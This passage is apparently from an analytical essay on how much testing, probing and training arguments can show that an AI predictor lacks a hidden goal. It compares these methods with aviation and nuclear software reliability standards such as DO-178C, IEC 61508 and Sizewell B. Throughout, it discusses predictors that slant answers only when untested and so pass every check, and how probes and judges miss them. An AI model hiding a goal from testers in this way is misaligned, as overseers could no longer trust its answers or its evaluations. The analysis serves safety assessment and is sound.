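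A minimum is even harder to establish for goals. Current models can recognise tests, which suggests a high s, but a goal might affect some test answers by accident, which suggests a lower one. Neither consideration gives a specific value for s.

Testers could try to measure s by deliberately training predictors to have goals and counting how many pass the tests, much as they would check a judge with planted failures. To show that s is below 9 in a billion, they would have to train about 330 million such predictors and catch every one. The result would hold only for the kinds of goal that testers know how to create.

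### Whether the priors are only guesses

One objection is that g, s and q are guesses, and that putting them into Bayes' rule makes them look more scientific than they are. Defenders of conservative methods can reply that the formula for unlimited testing requires only upper limits on g and s, because a higher value of either always gives a higher credence in a goal. The assessor doesn't have to say which goals are likely or how often a predictor with a goal would fail.

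An assessor who assumes less about the prior needs more evidence, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how much more for several cases in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In one case, an assessor wants to be 99 per cent sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits these three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure. Most of the apparent strength of the first result therefore came from details of the uniform prior that few assessors could have defended.

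The reply therefore spares people from inventing some parts of a prior, but the remaining numbers are as much a guess as before. Salako and Muhammad concede that the partial prior strongly influences the result, and that how best to obtain one from different kinds of evidence is still an open question. An assessor who can defend only the claim that g and s are each at most a half could, even after unlimited clean tests, have a credence of up to 33 per cent that the predictor has a goal, which would not persuade many people to rely on it.

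Zhao's thesis suggests making such results less pessimistic by discarding priors that no reasonable person would hold. The worst prior concentrates 5 per cent of the credence on a single failure rate just above zero, and Zhao argues that people rarely have a reason to single out one exact nonzero rate. Suppose the assessor instead spreads the credence in imperfect systems smoothly over the possible rates. In an illustration using one common family of curves, 10,000 clean tests then raise the credence in perfection to about 99.3 per cent instead of 94.7, and further tests bring it ever closer to certainty.

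This is sensible for most software, but not for a predictor that may have a goal. A predictor that serves its goal only when it isn't being tested can be expected to pass every test, so the assessor has a specific reason to put some credence on a failure rate of exactly zero in the tests. Zhao allows for exceptions of this sort when an assessor has detailed knowledge of how a system could fail. Dismissing the possibility as unreasonable would mean assuming that s is zero.

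Clean tests also do less than most evidence to settle disagreements. People who start with different priors normally move closer together as they see the same evidence, provided neither has ruled out the truth. Suppose one assessor starts with a 50 per cent credence that the predictor has a goal, another starts with 1 per cent, and both accept an s of 0.1. After unlimited clean tests, the first is at 9.1 per cent and the second at 0.1 per cent. The first assessor's odds that the predictor has a goal are 99 times the second's, both before and after the tests. To move closer together, the assessors would need evidence about how the predictor came to be as it is, or a different kind of test that fewer predictors with goals could pass.

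## Whether other kinds of evidence can make up the difference

Passing an unlimited number of tests multiplies the odds that a predictor has a goal by s, the share of predictors with goals that would pass every test. Nobody can show that s is near one in a billion, so an assessor who wants a very small credence in a goal needs other evidence. Developers could combine several checks, so that a predictor with a goal would have to get past all of them. They could read the network's internal activations as well as its answers, or argue from how they trained it. Each approach can produce a tiny estimate on paper, but someone still has to justify that estimate.

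### Multiplying several checks

Suppose that only one in 1,000 predictors with goals would pass each of three checks. If the results are independent, one in a billion would pass all three. Testers could support each one-in-1,000 figure by training about 3,000 predictors with planted goals and catching every one. Supporting the one-in-a-billion figure directly would take three billion such predictors.

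Software engineers have tried something similar to make flight computers more reliable. Several teams write a program to the same specification, the computer runs all the versions, and a voter passes on the majority answer. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli (1991) work through the case of three versions that each fail on one input in a million. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. With p for the failure rate of each version, and if the versions fail independently, the chance of this is

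3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

per input. At one input a second, this comes to about one in 100 million per hour, which is inside the ultra-high reliability region. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Nearly all of the apparent reliability therefore comes from the assumption.

Butler and Finelli consider the assumption reasonable for physical faults in hardware, because engineers can put the components in separate cases, with separate power supplies and no electrical connection. But programming errors come from faulty human reasoning, and two teams that never meet can still make the same mistake.

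Could an experiment show that the versions fail independently? Following an argument by Miller, Butler and Finelli split the chance that versions 1 and 2 fail together into two parts:

P(E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>) = P(E<sub>1</sub>)P(E<sub>2</sub>) + [P(E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>) − P(E<sub>1</sub>)P(E<sub>2</sub>)]

The product is the chance under independence, and the bracket is the excess from shared failures. The tester has to show that the bracket is negligible. But the whole system fails whenever two versions fail together, so the chance of a joint failure can't exceed the chance of a system failure. If the system's failure rate is to be 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, every pair of versions must have a joint failure rate at least that low. By the rule of three, supporting this takes a trillion inputs without a joint failure, as many as testing the whole system as a black box would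 take. Supporting a rate of one in a million for a single version takes only three million.

Refuting independence takes far fewer inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together so often that they rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. The experiment shows that writing programs separately is not a good enough reason to multiply their failure rates. Because it covered only one programming problem, it does not show that voting is useless or that all programs share faults.

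Predictors would probably have more in common than those programs did, because developers would train them on much the same texts. Suppose each of three predictors slants one answer in a million, and when one slants an answer, each of the others has a one-in-100 chance of slanting it too. The chance that at least two slant a given answer is then up to 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is 10,000 times the chance for independent predictors.

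Different checks on a single predictor can share a weakness too. A predictor capable enough to hide its goal from a judge may also be able to hide it from other checks. If one in 1,000 predictors with goals can hide them from everything the testers might try, then s is at least one in 1,000, however many checks they add.

### One complex channel and one simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a design that lets engineers multiply two modest numbers without showing that two programs fail independently. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. Channel A does the normal work and can be as complex as necessary. Channel B is very simple and can do little more than bring the system to a safe state when A fails dangerously. The system fails dangerously only if both channels fail.

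Let p<sub>A</sub> be the chance that A fails dangerously on a random demand, and let p<sub>B</sub> be the probability that B is imperfect. The chance that the system fails dangerously on a random demand is then at most

p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

A perfect channel B never fails, so the system can fail dangerously only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. A demand that is unusually hard for A may also be hard for B, but its difficulty does not affect whether B contains a fault.

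The result depends on several conditions. The system needs a guaranteed safe state and an infallible way of telling that A has failed, and B has to be simple enough for an assessor to believe that it may be perfect. The assessor also has to estimate p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, and doubts about them may have a common source. If the engineers misunderstood the requirements, for example, both channels could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes that would defeat both channels. With P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> for the assessor's average estimates, the chance of a dangerous failure becomes

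C + (1 − C) × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are both one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000, the lowest probability of common-cause faults that British nuclear engineers may claim. The result is 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and proving B perfect would reduce it only to 1.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The example mixes units, because the nuclear limit is per hour of operation and the formula is per demand, but it still shows how C soon becomes the largest term.

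This design could help with some uses of a predictor. Suppose an authority consults a predictor before restarting a reactor, and a simple circuit blocks the restart if the temperature or pressure is outside a fixed range. The reactor is safe while it stays off. If the circuit can prevent a given accident, a slanted forecast can cause that accident only if the circuit is faulty. The authority could justify a low risk estimate for such accidents without knowing whether the predictor has a goal. But nobody can write a simple program that recognises a slanted forecast about a merger, and no safe state remains once people have traded on it.

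The scaffold in the Scientist AI design withholds risky answers, but it can't be relied on as channel B because it gets its estimate of the risk from the predictor itself. A predictor with a goal could slant both the answer and the estimate, and C would then be almost as large as the chance of a slanted answer. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and acknowledge that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

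### Reading the network instead of its answers

A white-box probe might find signs of a goal, or of a hidden condition, in the activations of a predictor that answers honestly in every test. Srivastava describes a probe's quality by γ, which is the share of inputs with the condition that the probe flags, plus the share of inputs without it that the probe does not flag, minus one. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and one that guesses has γ = 0.

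The tester wants to know the predictor's risk in real use, which is the average harm per answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe flags some share of real queries, and because the tester knows how often it makes mistakes, it is easy to correct this share. If the probe wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary queries, for example, the tester subtracts 0.1 from the flagged share and divides by γ to estimate how often the condition really holds. The tester combines this with the average harm that test answers do with and without the condition. Let r be the error that the tester will tolerate in the estimated risk, and let η be the chance of a larger error. According to Srivastava, it is enough to collect

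18 / (γ<sup>2</sup>r<sup>2</sup>) × ln(12/η)

queries from real use, and as many again from tests. With γ = 0.8, η = 0.05 and r = 0.001, this is about 154 million of each. The number grows with the square of the precision:

| Tolerated error in the risk | Queries from real use | Time at a billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 154 million | 4 hours |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 420 years |
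| 1 in a billion | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 420 million years |

Three billion tests without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of at most one in a billion. But an imperfect probe, like an imperfect judge, raises false alarms, so the tester has to detect a slight increase over the false-alarm rate, which takes more tests.

These numbers are sufficient, but a tester could often manage with far fewer. Suppose the tester wants only to estimate how often a rare condition holds, using the probe that is right 90 per cent of the time. About 560,000 queries would reduce two standard errors to 0.001. Reducing them to one in a billion would take 5.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> queries even by this more favourable calculation, or about 1.5 million years at a billion queries a day.

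The formula also assumes that the tester has a fair sample of real queries, which Srivastava's black-box testers lack. If a judge could recognise the harm in the answers to those queries, the tester could average the harm without using a probe. By the same kind of calculation, this would take about 1.8 million answers for a tolerated error of 0.001. A probe is more useful when nobody can judge the real answers. The tester then has to learn from the test answers what the predictor does under the hidden condition, even though that condition is rare in tests.

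The proof goes wrong in estimating the harm that the predictor does under the condition. Srivastava starts from the average harm of all flagged test answers and corrects it for the probe's errors, but the correction does not account for the fact that nearly all flags are false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose a predictor does harm always and only under the condition, which holds for one test question in 1,000 and for half of all real queries. The true risk is 0.5, but with the same 90 per cent probe, the estimate settles at about 0.0045, however many queries the tester collects.

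A tester could repair the correction by accounting for how many of the flags are false. The repaired estimate would need many more test questions, because it depends on the few that meet the condition. If no questions meet it, the tests contain no information about what the predictor does when the condition holds. The preprint's claimed figure of 154 million therefore does not hold for the rare conditions that most concern a tester.

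Even with a correct formula, the tester would have to know the probe's accuracy very precisely. If the probe passes 89.9 per cent of ordinary queries but the tester believes it passes 90 per cent, the estimated frequency of the condition will be wrong by 0.00125, which is more than the tolerated error of 0.001. For a tolerated error of one in a billion, the tester would have to know this percentage to about one part in a billion. It is also hard to measure how often a probe detects a hidden condition that nobody has found.

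Testers can check a probe on planted goals, as they would check a judge on planted failures. Suppose the probe misses less than 1 per cent of predictors that have planted goals but pass every ordinary test. If goals that arise by accident are about as easy for the probe to detect, a clean reading would reduce the odds of a goal by a factor of 100 or more, which is much more than additional ordinary tests could achieve once s is the limit. To reach one in a billion by this method, the tester would again need hundreds of millions of predictors with planted goals.

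### Arguing from how the predictor was trained

Bengio and colleagues take a different approach. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor in the first place, and they prove that, under their assumptions, the chance is at most

C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

The designers specify a harmful event, such as severe harm to the mental health of many chatbot users. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, with the scaffold withholding risky answers, would raise the log-odds of this event by more than a fixed amount compared with giving no answers.

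Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from those of the Bayesian posterior. Training starts from a network with random weights. Some share of the possible starting networks in each band is dangerous, and R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest of these shares. Training makes some predictors in a band more likely than others, and C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which it can raise the dangerous share of any band. If R<sub>shell</sub> were one in a trillion and C<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

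At any point in training, the chance that the predictor is dangerous is the average of the bands' dangerous shares, weighted by how likely the predictor is to be in each band. No band's share can exceed C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>, so the average cannot exceed it either. The proof uses bands because training is supposed to move a predictor from high loss to low loss. The bound holds however much the predictor moves between bands, and it is affected only if training favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate ones.

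We still need a reason to expect either factor to be small. For C<sub>bad</sub>, the argument is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if they shared some feature that helps a network to learn.

For R<sub>shell</sub>, Bengio and colleagues rely on the number of errors that would have to fit together, such as the 10,000 misjudged replies in their chatbot example. If one predictor in 100 made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be

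(1/100)<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>

They offer this calculation only as an illustration of scale. It assumes independence, which their theorem does not, and multiplies 10,000 factors where the calculation for three program versions multiplied two. But all of a predictor's answers come from the same weights, so a single tendency to underestimate psychological harm could produce all 10,000 errors. If one starting network in a million in some band had a strong enough tendency of this kind, R<sub>shell</sub> would be at least one in a million.

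Bengio and colleagues reply that broad errors tend to put a predictor in a different band, because they increase its loss. This does not reduce R<sub>shell</sub>, which is the largest share in any band, including those with high loss. But they also derive a sharper bound that treats each band separately, so that only the bands where the predictor is likely to end up matter much. They require a substantial proportion of the training questions to be about harm, so a general tendency to underestimate harm would increase the loss considerably. A predictor with very low loss could then have such a tendency only to a small degree, though it might still underestimate harm in situations that the training questions rarely covered.

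The sharper version replaces independence with geometry. Imagine a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space that has one dimension for each query. In the simplest case, all the arrows in a band have the same length, and every direction is equally likely. If the space has d dimensions, and m of them concern the harm, an average share m/d of an arrow's squared length lies in those m dimensions. The chance that this share is v or more, for any v above the average, is at most

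exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) and b = m/d

Suppose d is a million and m is 10,000, so the average share is 1 per cent. The chance of a share of 2 per cent or more is then below 10<sup>−849</sup>. Random arrows in so many dimensions hardly ever have a share far from the average, which is the main reason Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be so rare.

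Three other factors in the formula raise the bound. They account for the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, any bias in the starting networks, and the possibility that training favours dangerous predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithms of the first and last factors to grow no faster than in proportion to m. Suppose the three logarithms add up to 10,000, so the factors multiply the bound by e<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>4,343</sup>. If a predictor becomes dangerous when 2 per cent of its squared error concerns the harm, the bound is then far above 1 and rules nothing out. If it takes 5 per cent, the bound is about 10<sup>−4,600</sup>. The assurance the theory gives therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

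Real networks also may not resemble the simplest case. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. Networks with the same loss can differ greatly in those directions.

### Whether anyone could measure the two factors

Bengio and colleagues report no measurements of R<sub>shell</sub> or C<sub>bad</sub>, and say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many networks from random starting points, noting the loss bands where training tends to end, and searching those bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could show that R<sub>shell</sub> is not small, but it could not certify that R<sub>shell</sub> is small.

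Random sampling could not easily provide the missing evidence. To support an R<sub>shell</sub> below one in a billion, the tester would have to sample three billion starting networks from every relevant band and find none dangerous. Random networks take little compute to generate, but hardly any would have the low loss of a trained predictor. The tester would therefore need a way to draw fair samples from the low-loss bands. Bengio and colleagues mention some candidates, including techniques from statistical physics and a noisy form of training called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The tester would also have to decide whether each sampled network was dangerous, which depends on everything that might happen if someone deployed it.

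For C<sub>bad</sub>, Bengio and colleagues propose comparing predictors with similar loss and checking whether anything that influences training, such as the gradients, predicts which are dangerous. If so, training might be favouring dangerous predictors by accident. A researcher could try this on a stand-in for danger, such as a tendency to underestimate one particular harm. A negative result would be mildly reassuring but might not apply to other harms.

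An assessor would also have to establish that the training was consequence-invariant, a requirement that Bengio and colleagues state both informally and formally. The informal version bans training signals that depend on consequences, and an auditor could check much of it by reading the training code and the records of how developers chose between saved versions of the model. The formal version requires training to treat any two predictors alike if they differ only by a symmetrical exchange of future events, such as swapping up and down for the counter. Black-box tests could hardly certify this, but Bengio and colleagues believe that developers could design a training objective to satisfy it by definition. The researchers have not yet worked out exactly how the two versions are related.

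A small amount of selection by consequences would not necessarily ruin the argument. Suppose a company trains five predictors and keeps the one that customers liked best in a trial. This can raise the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor by at most a factor of five, because at least one of the five would already have to be dangerous. Training that uses customers' reactions at each of a million steps is much more worrying, because each step can build on the previous ones.

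For readers who doubt that C<sub>bad</sub> is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so if the posterior is safe to deploy, the predictor is too in the limit. But this result does not quantify how safe a predictor is after a finite amount of training, which is all that any real predictor gets.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

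Even if somebody did calculate a bound of 10<sup>−4,600</sup>, an assessor should not adopt it as a credence, because the argument behind it might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg discuss this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. The assessor's credence that a predictor is dangerous has two parts:

P(dangerous) = P(dangerous | sound) × P(sound) + P(dangerous | unsound) × P(unsound)

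Here "sound" means that the argument has true premises and valid reasoning. If the argument is sound, the first part is negligible. The second part depends on how likely the argument is to be unsound and on what the assessor would believe without it.

The case for Scientist AI depends on four main premises: dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band, training does not favour them much, training is consequence-invariant, and nobody has skewed the data or the starting assumptions towards a harmful result. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure of each premise. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 4 per cent. If the assessor would give 10 per cent credence to the predictor being dangerous if a premise were false, the chance that the argument fails and the predictor is dangerous is as much as 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. Replacing 10<sup>−4,600</sup> with an even smaller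 number would not change this. To get below one in a billion, the assessor would have to put the chance that the argument is unsound below one in 100 million.

Hardly anyone could claim that much confidence in a new argument about an unfinished machine. One reason for doubt is that the mathematics may contain mistakes. Srivastava's preprint presents every theorem as derived from first principles, yet it contains the faulty correction for the probe and an incorrect extension of the bound for adaptive testers. The proof by Bengio and colleagues is simple enough to check in a few minutes, so most of the doubt about their argument concerns its premises.

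Clean tests may do little to reduce the remaining doubt. If one in ten dangerous predictors would pass every test, unlimited clean tests would lower the credence that the predictor is dangerous from one in 250 to about one in 2,500. This assumes the predictors for which the training argument fails are no better than other dangerous predictors at passing tests. The argument fails, for example, if training left a hidden condition in the network because hardly any training question met it. If hardly any test question meets it either, the predictor will probably pass the tests too, and the credence will stay close to one in 250.

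## The levels demanded in aviation and nuclear safety, compared with what is attainable

Suppose tests and arguments leave an assessor with a credence of one in 2,500 that a predictor is dangerous. Whether this is low enough depends on how much risk people will accept. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have set and published numerical levels for their own industries. Aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour applies to each kind of failure separately, and regulators do not expect anyone to demonstrate it for software by testing.

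### Where one in a billion comes from

In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers, the US Federal Aviation Administration groups failures by how bad their effects would be. A manufacturer lists the ways in which the aircraft's systems could fail, called failure conditions, and each has to stay below a limit:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
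|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. It roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them:

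10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>

Two of these three inputs were rough guesses. If the authority had assumed ten failure conditions instead of 100, the limit would now be one in 100 million. The FAA has kept the original limit because aircraft designed to meet it have had an acceptable safety record, and says the limit is not a target for the accident rate.

The limit is less strict for a whole fleet than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total, and a failure condition that only just meets the limit has about a 6 per cent chance of occurring at some point. If the type had 100 such conditions, we should expect about six accidents.

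### How the FAA uses the figure

Manufacturers support this limit by calculation, not by flying a new aircraft for three billion hours. Engineers work out which failures would have to coincide to cause a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. In one FAA example, a hidden fault has a one-in-1,000 chance of already being present and a second component fails once in a million flight hours, so the combined rate is one in a billion per hour. Supporting the second component's rate takes about three million hours without a failure, which many components in service can accumulate together.

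The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the manufacturer has to look for single events that could cause both, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error. The FAA also tells manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. Under this rule, if one slanted answer from a predictor could bring down an aircraft, the design would normally be unacceptable, even with good evidence that such answers occur less than once in a billion hours.

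The FAA treats software differently from the components in this calculation. It accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can identify all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Manufacturers can instead use development assurance, in which they write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

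DO-178C is the main standard for aviation software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes its warning that developing a program to one of the standard's levels does not mean the program can be assigned a failure rate. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from measurements of the development process, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. A flight control program can therefore enter service without anyone having shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

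Development assurance would be hard to apply to a predictor. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "ignore this sensor if it disagrees with the other two" to particular lines of code, then inspect and test those lines. A neural network's weights are set by training, and nobody knows how to trace "has no goals" to any of them. Assessors could still use the method on the scaffold and the training code, which people write.

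The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations can happen in so many ways that it could not define scenarios for calculating how likely the equipment is to fail when people need it. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

### Whether software should be certified without a failure rate

Littlewood and Strigini wrote their 1993 paper partly because they were dissatisfied with DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. They thought the industry demanded a tiny failure probability, admitted that nobody could prove it, and then settled for another method that was also insufficient. In their 2011 retrospective, they acknowledged that some people had called this a caricature but maintained that the problem remained.

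Littlewood and Strigini also described two groups who disagreed with them. Some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults, and think that asking for them wastes money and encourages self-deception. Others say that DO-178B was right not to require a probability of one in a billion, since nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between certification methods depends on how likely each is to let through a system that will have too many accidents, so people who refuse to discuss that probability cannot settle which method is better.

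Daniels and Tudor side with the first group. Software does not corrode or wear out as mechanical parts do, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those circumstances recur exactly. They give the example of a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535, which works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on the leap day in 2020.

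These examples show how misleading a clean test record can be, but not that software has no failure rate. In both cases the tests left out a condition that would certainly arise in use. If the testers had started the counter at random values, or set the clock to random dates, the usual bound would have been valid. Defenders of statistical testing say the randomness is in the inputs. A program may respond to each input in a fixed way, but nobody knows when an input that makes it fail will arrive.

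A predictor without memory avoids the first problem because it cannot carry a counter from one query to the next, but it can still have the second because today's testers cannot reproduce next year's news. Daniels and Tudor make the related point that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives a million hours of operation but does not show how the program will behave after a month, when its surroundings may have changed.

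Neither side has much data. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry has not even recorded how often properties that engineers "proved" about programs turned out to be false. The best evidence for the present approach is probably aviation's safety record, but this reflects backup systems and pilots as well as software. For most aircraft types, the record is also too short to confirm that the failure rate is within the limit of 1 in a billion per hour. A fleet that had flown 100 million hours without a particular catastrophic failure would support a rate below 3 in 100 million per hour, 30 times the limit.

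Regulators disagree about how far to rely on development assurance. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European regulator, EASA, does not accept it as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable all the flight controls. EASA favours separately developed versions of the software, but the FAA has taken a different view. The benefit of separate versions is also uncertain. Hatton reanalysed Knight and Leveson's experiment and estimated that a vote among three versions improves reliability by a factor of 5 to 9. This gain is useful, but it would still leave a failure rate of one in a million far above one in a billion.

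### Nuclear goals and demands

Nuclear regulators set goals for the whole plant and for its most important parts. STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, notes that many countries require a risk analysis of each plant and set a goal for how often its core may melt. These goals are usually stated per reactor-year. For example, a goal of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years equals one in about 88 million hours. That is roughly nine times as strict as the Concorde calculation, which allowed one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours across all systems together.

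A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so engineers state its reliability per demand. Suppose a reactor needs this protection once a year and its core will melt if the system fails. A failure rate of one in 10,000 demands would then cause an average of one core melt in 10,000 years, the most the safety goal allows. Because demands are so rare, a nuclear plant can meet a strict hourly goal with a failure rate per demand that looks quite high beside aviation's figure.

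Finnish rules, as quoted by STUK, required the emergency shutdown to have less than a one in 100,000 chance of failing per demand, "with a good confidence". Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take 300,000 tests without a failure.

### The limits on claims in the UK

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation goes further and limits the reliability an operator may claim for software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its guidance for inspectors, puts the lowest failure rate that anyone can justify with current methods for a single computer-based safety system at one in 10,000 demands. Without a special justification, an operator should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands.

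An operator who wants to claim more mainly needs evidence that the developers specified, built and tested the system to a high standard, and an examination of the finished software by an independent team, preferably using different methods. The ONR says most of the case should rest on such examinations, because international standards treat software reliability as something engineers can usually assess only qualitatively.

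The number of statistical tests needed to support a reliability claim depends heavily on the confidence level. The ONR asks for about 46,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence. For a best estimate in a risk model, where 50 per cent confidence may be enough, about 7,000 tests support the same claim. Anyone comparing two such claims about a predictor would need to check that both use the same confidence level.

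The limit of one in 10,000 dates back to at least 1998, when Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield reported it in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* on behalf of a group that advised the British nuclear authorities. They also supported a limit of one in 100,000 for several channels running identical software. This second limit is per demand, not per hour as in the earlier example of a complex and a simple channel. The group recommended that no safety case depend on software being more reliable than anyone can demonstrate.

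### Sizewell B

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, but the lowest failure rate that a single computer-based system could support was a thousand times higher, at one in 10,000.

In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister explained that the reactor's primary protection system used computers and the secondary system did not. Inspectors would not let the operator use the primary system's software until they had an acceptable safety case.

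*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the primary system was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. This is slightly more than the 4,600 tests without failure needed for 99 per cent confidence. If the requirement of one failure in 10 million demands covered both systems together, the secondary system could fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the demands on which the primary failed.

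These tests were fairly easy to judge because, as Bishop and Povyakalo point out, every simulated incident should make the system shut down the reactor, so the tester only has to check whether it did. The secondary system is also much simpler to reason about than a second predictor would be. It has no software that could contain the same programming mistake.

Requirements have since become stricter. The proposed UK EPR, a later reactor design, needed a protection system that fails no more than once in a billion demands, which Littlewood and Strigini found discouraging. Two computer-based systems that each reached the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands would together achieve only one in 100 million, even if their failures were completely independent. Littlewood and colleagues had already called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they rest on complete independence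 between software systems.

The ONR also limits the credit given for combining weak safeguards. If several low-integrity control systems each reduce the risk of the same accident, inspectors should normally accept a claimed combined failure probability no lower than about one in ten. Suppose a predictor had three checks that each caught 90 per cent of slanted answers. If a regulator applied this rule, the developer could claim only that about one slanted answer in ten gets through, rather than the one in 1,000 obtained by multiplying the three failure rates.

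### The four levels of IEC 61508

Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a system that acts only on demand, each level covers a range of failure rates per demand. For one that works continuously, the range is per hour. At 95 per cent confidence, they require the following amounts of testing without a failure:

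| SIL | Failure rate per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 30 to 300 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 to 3 million |
| 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 300 to 3,000 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 million to 30 million |
| 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 3,000 to 30,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million to 300 million |
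| 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 30,000 to 300,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 300 million to 3 billion |

Ladkin gives the smaller number of tests for each level, which is enough to show that a system belongs in that level. The table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from the standard gives the larger number, which supports a claim at the strictest end of the level. Two engineers could therefore give testing requirements for SIL 4 that differ by a factor of ten and both be right.

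The numbers also do not apply directly to software. Ladkin explains that IEC 61508 sets them for safety functions, which always need some hardware, and that it classes software failures as systematic, not random. For software, the standard mainly recommends development practices, which become more demanding at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users had never agreed on what failure rate those practices achieve. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program may be perfect, not that its failure rate is below a particular limit.

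### What tests of a predictor could support

The following table gives the number of tests without a failure needed at 95 per cent confidence for the main levels above:

| Requirement or claim | Level | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B, primary system | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 |
| UK limit for one computer-based system | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 |
| Finnish emergency shutdown | 1 in 100,000 demands | 300,000 |
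| Sizewell B, protection system | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million |
| UK EPR, protection system | 1 in a billion demands | 3 billion |
| Aviation, one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

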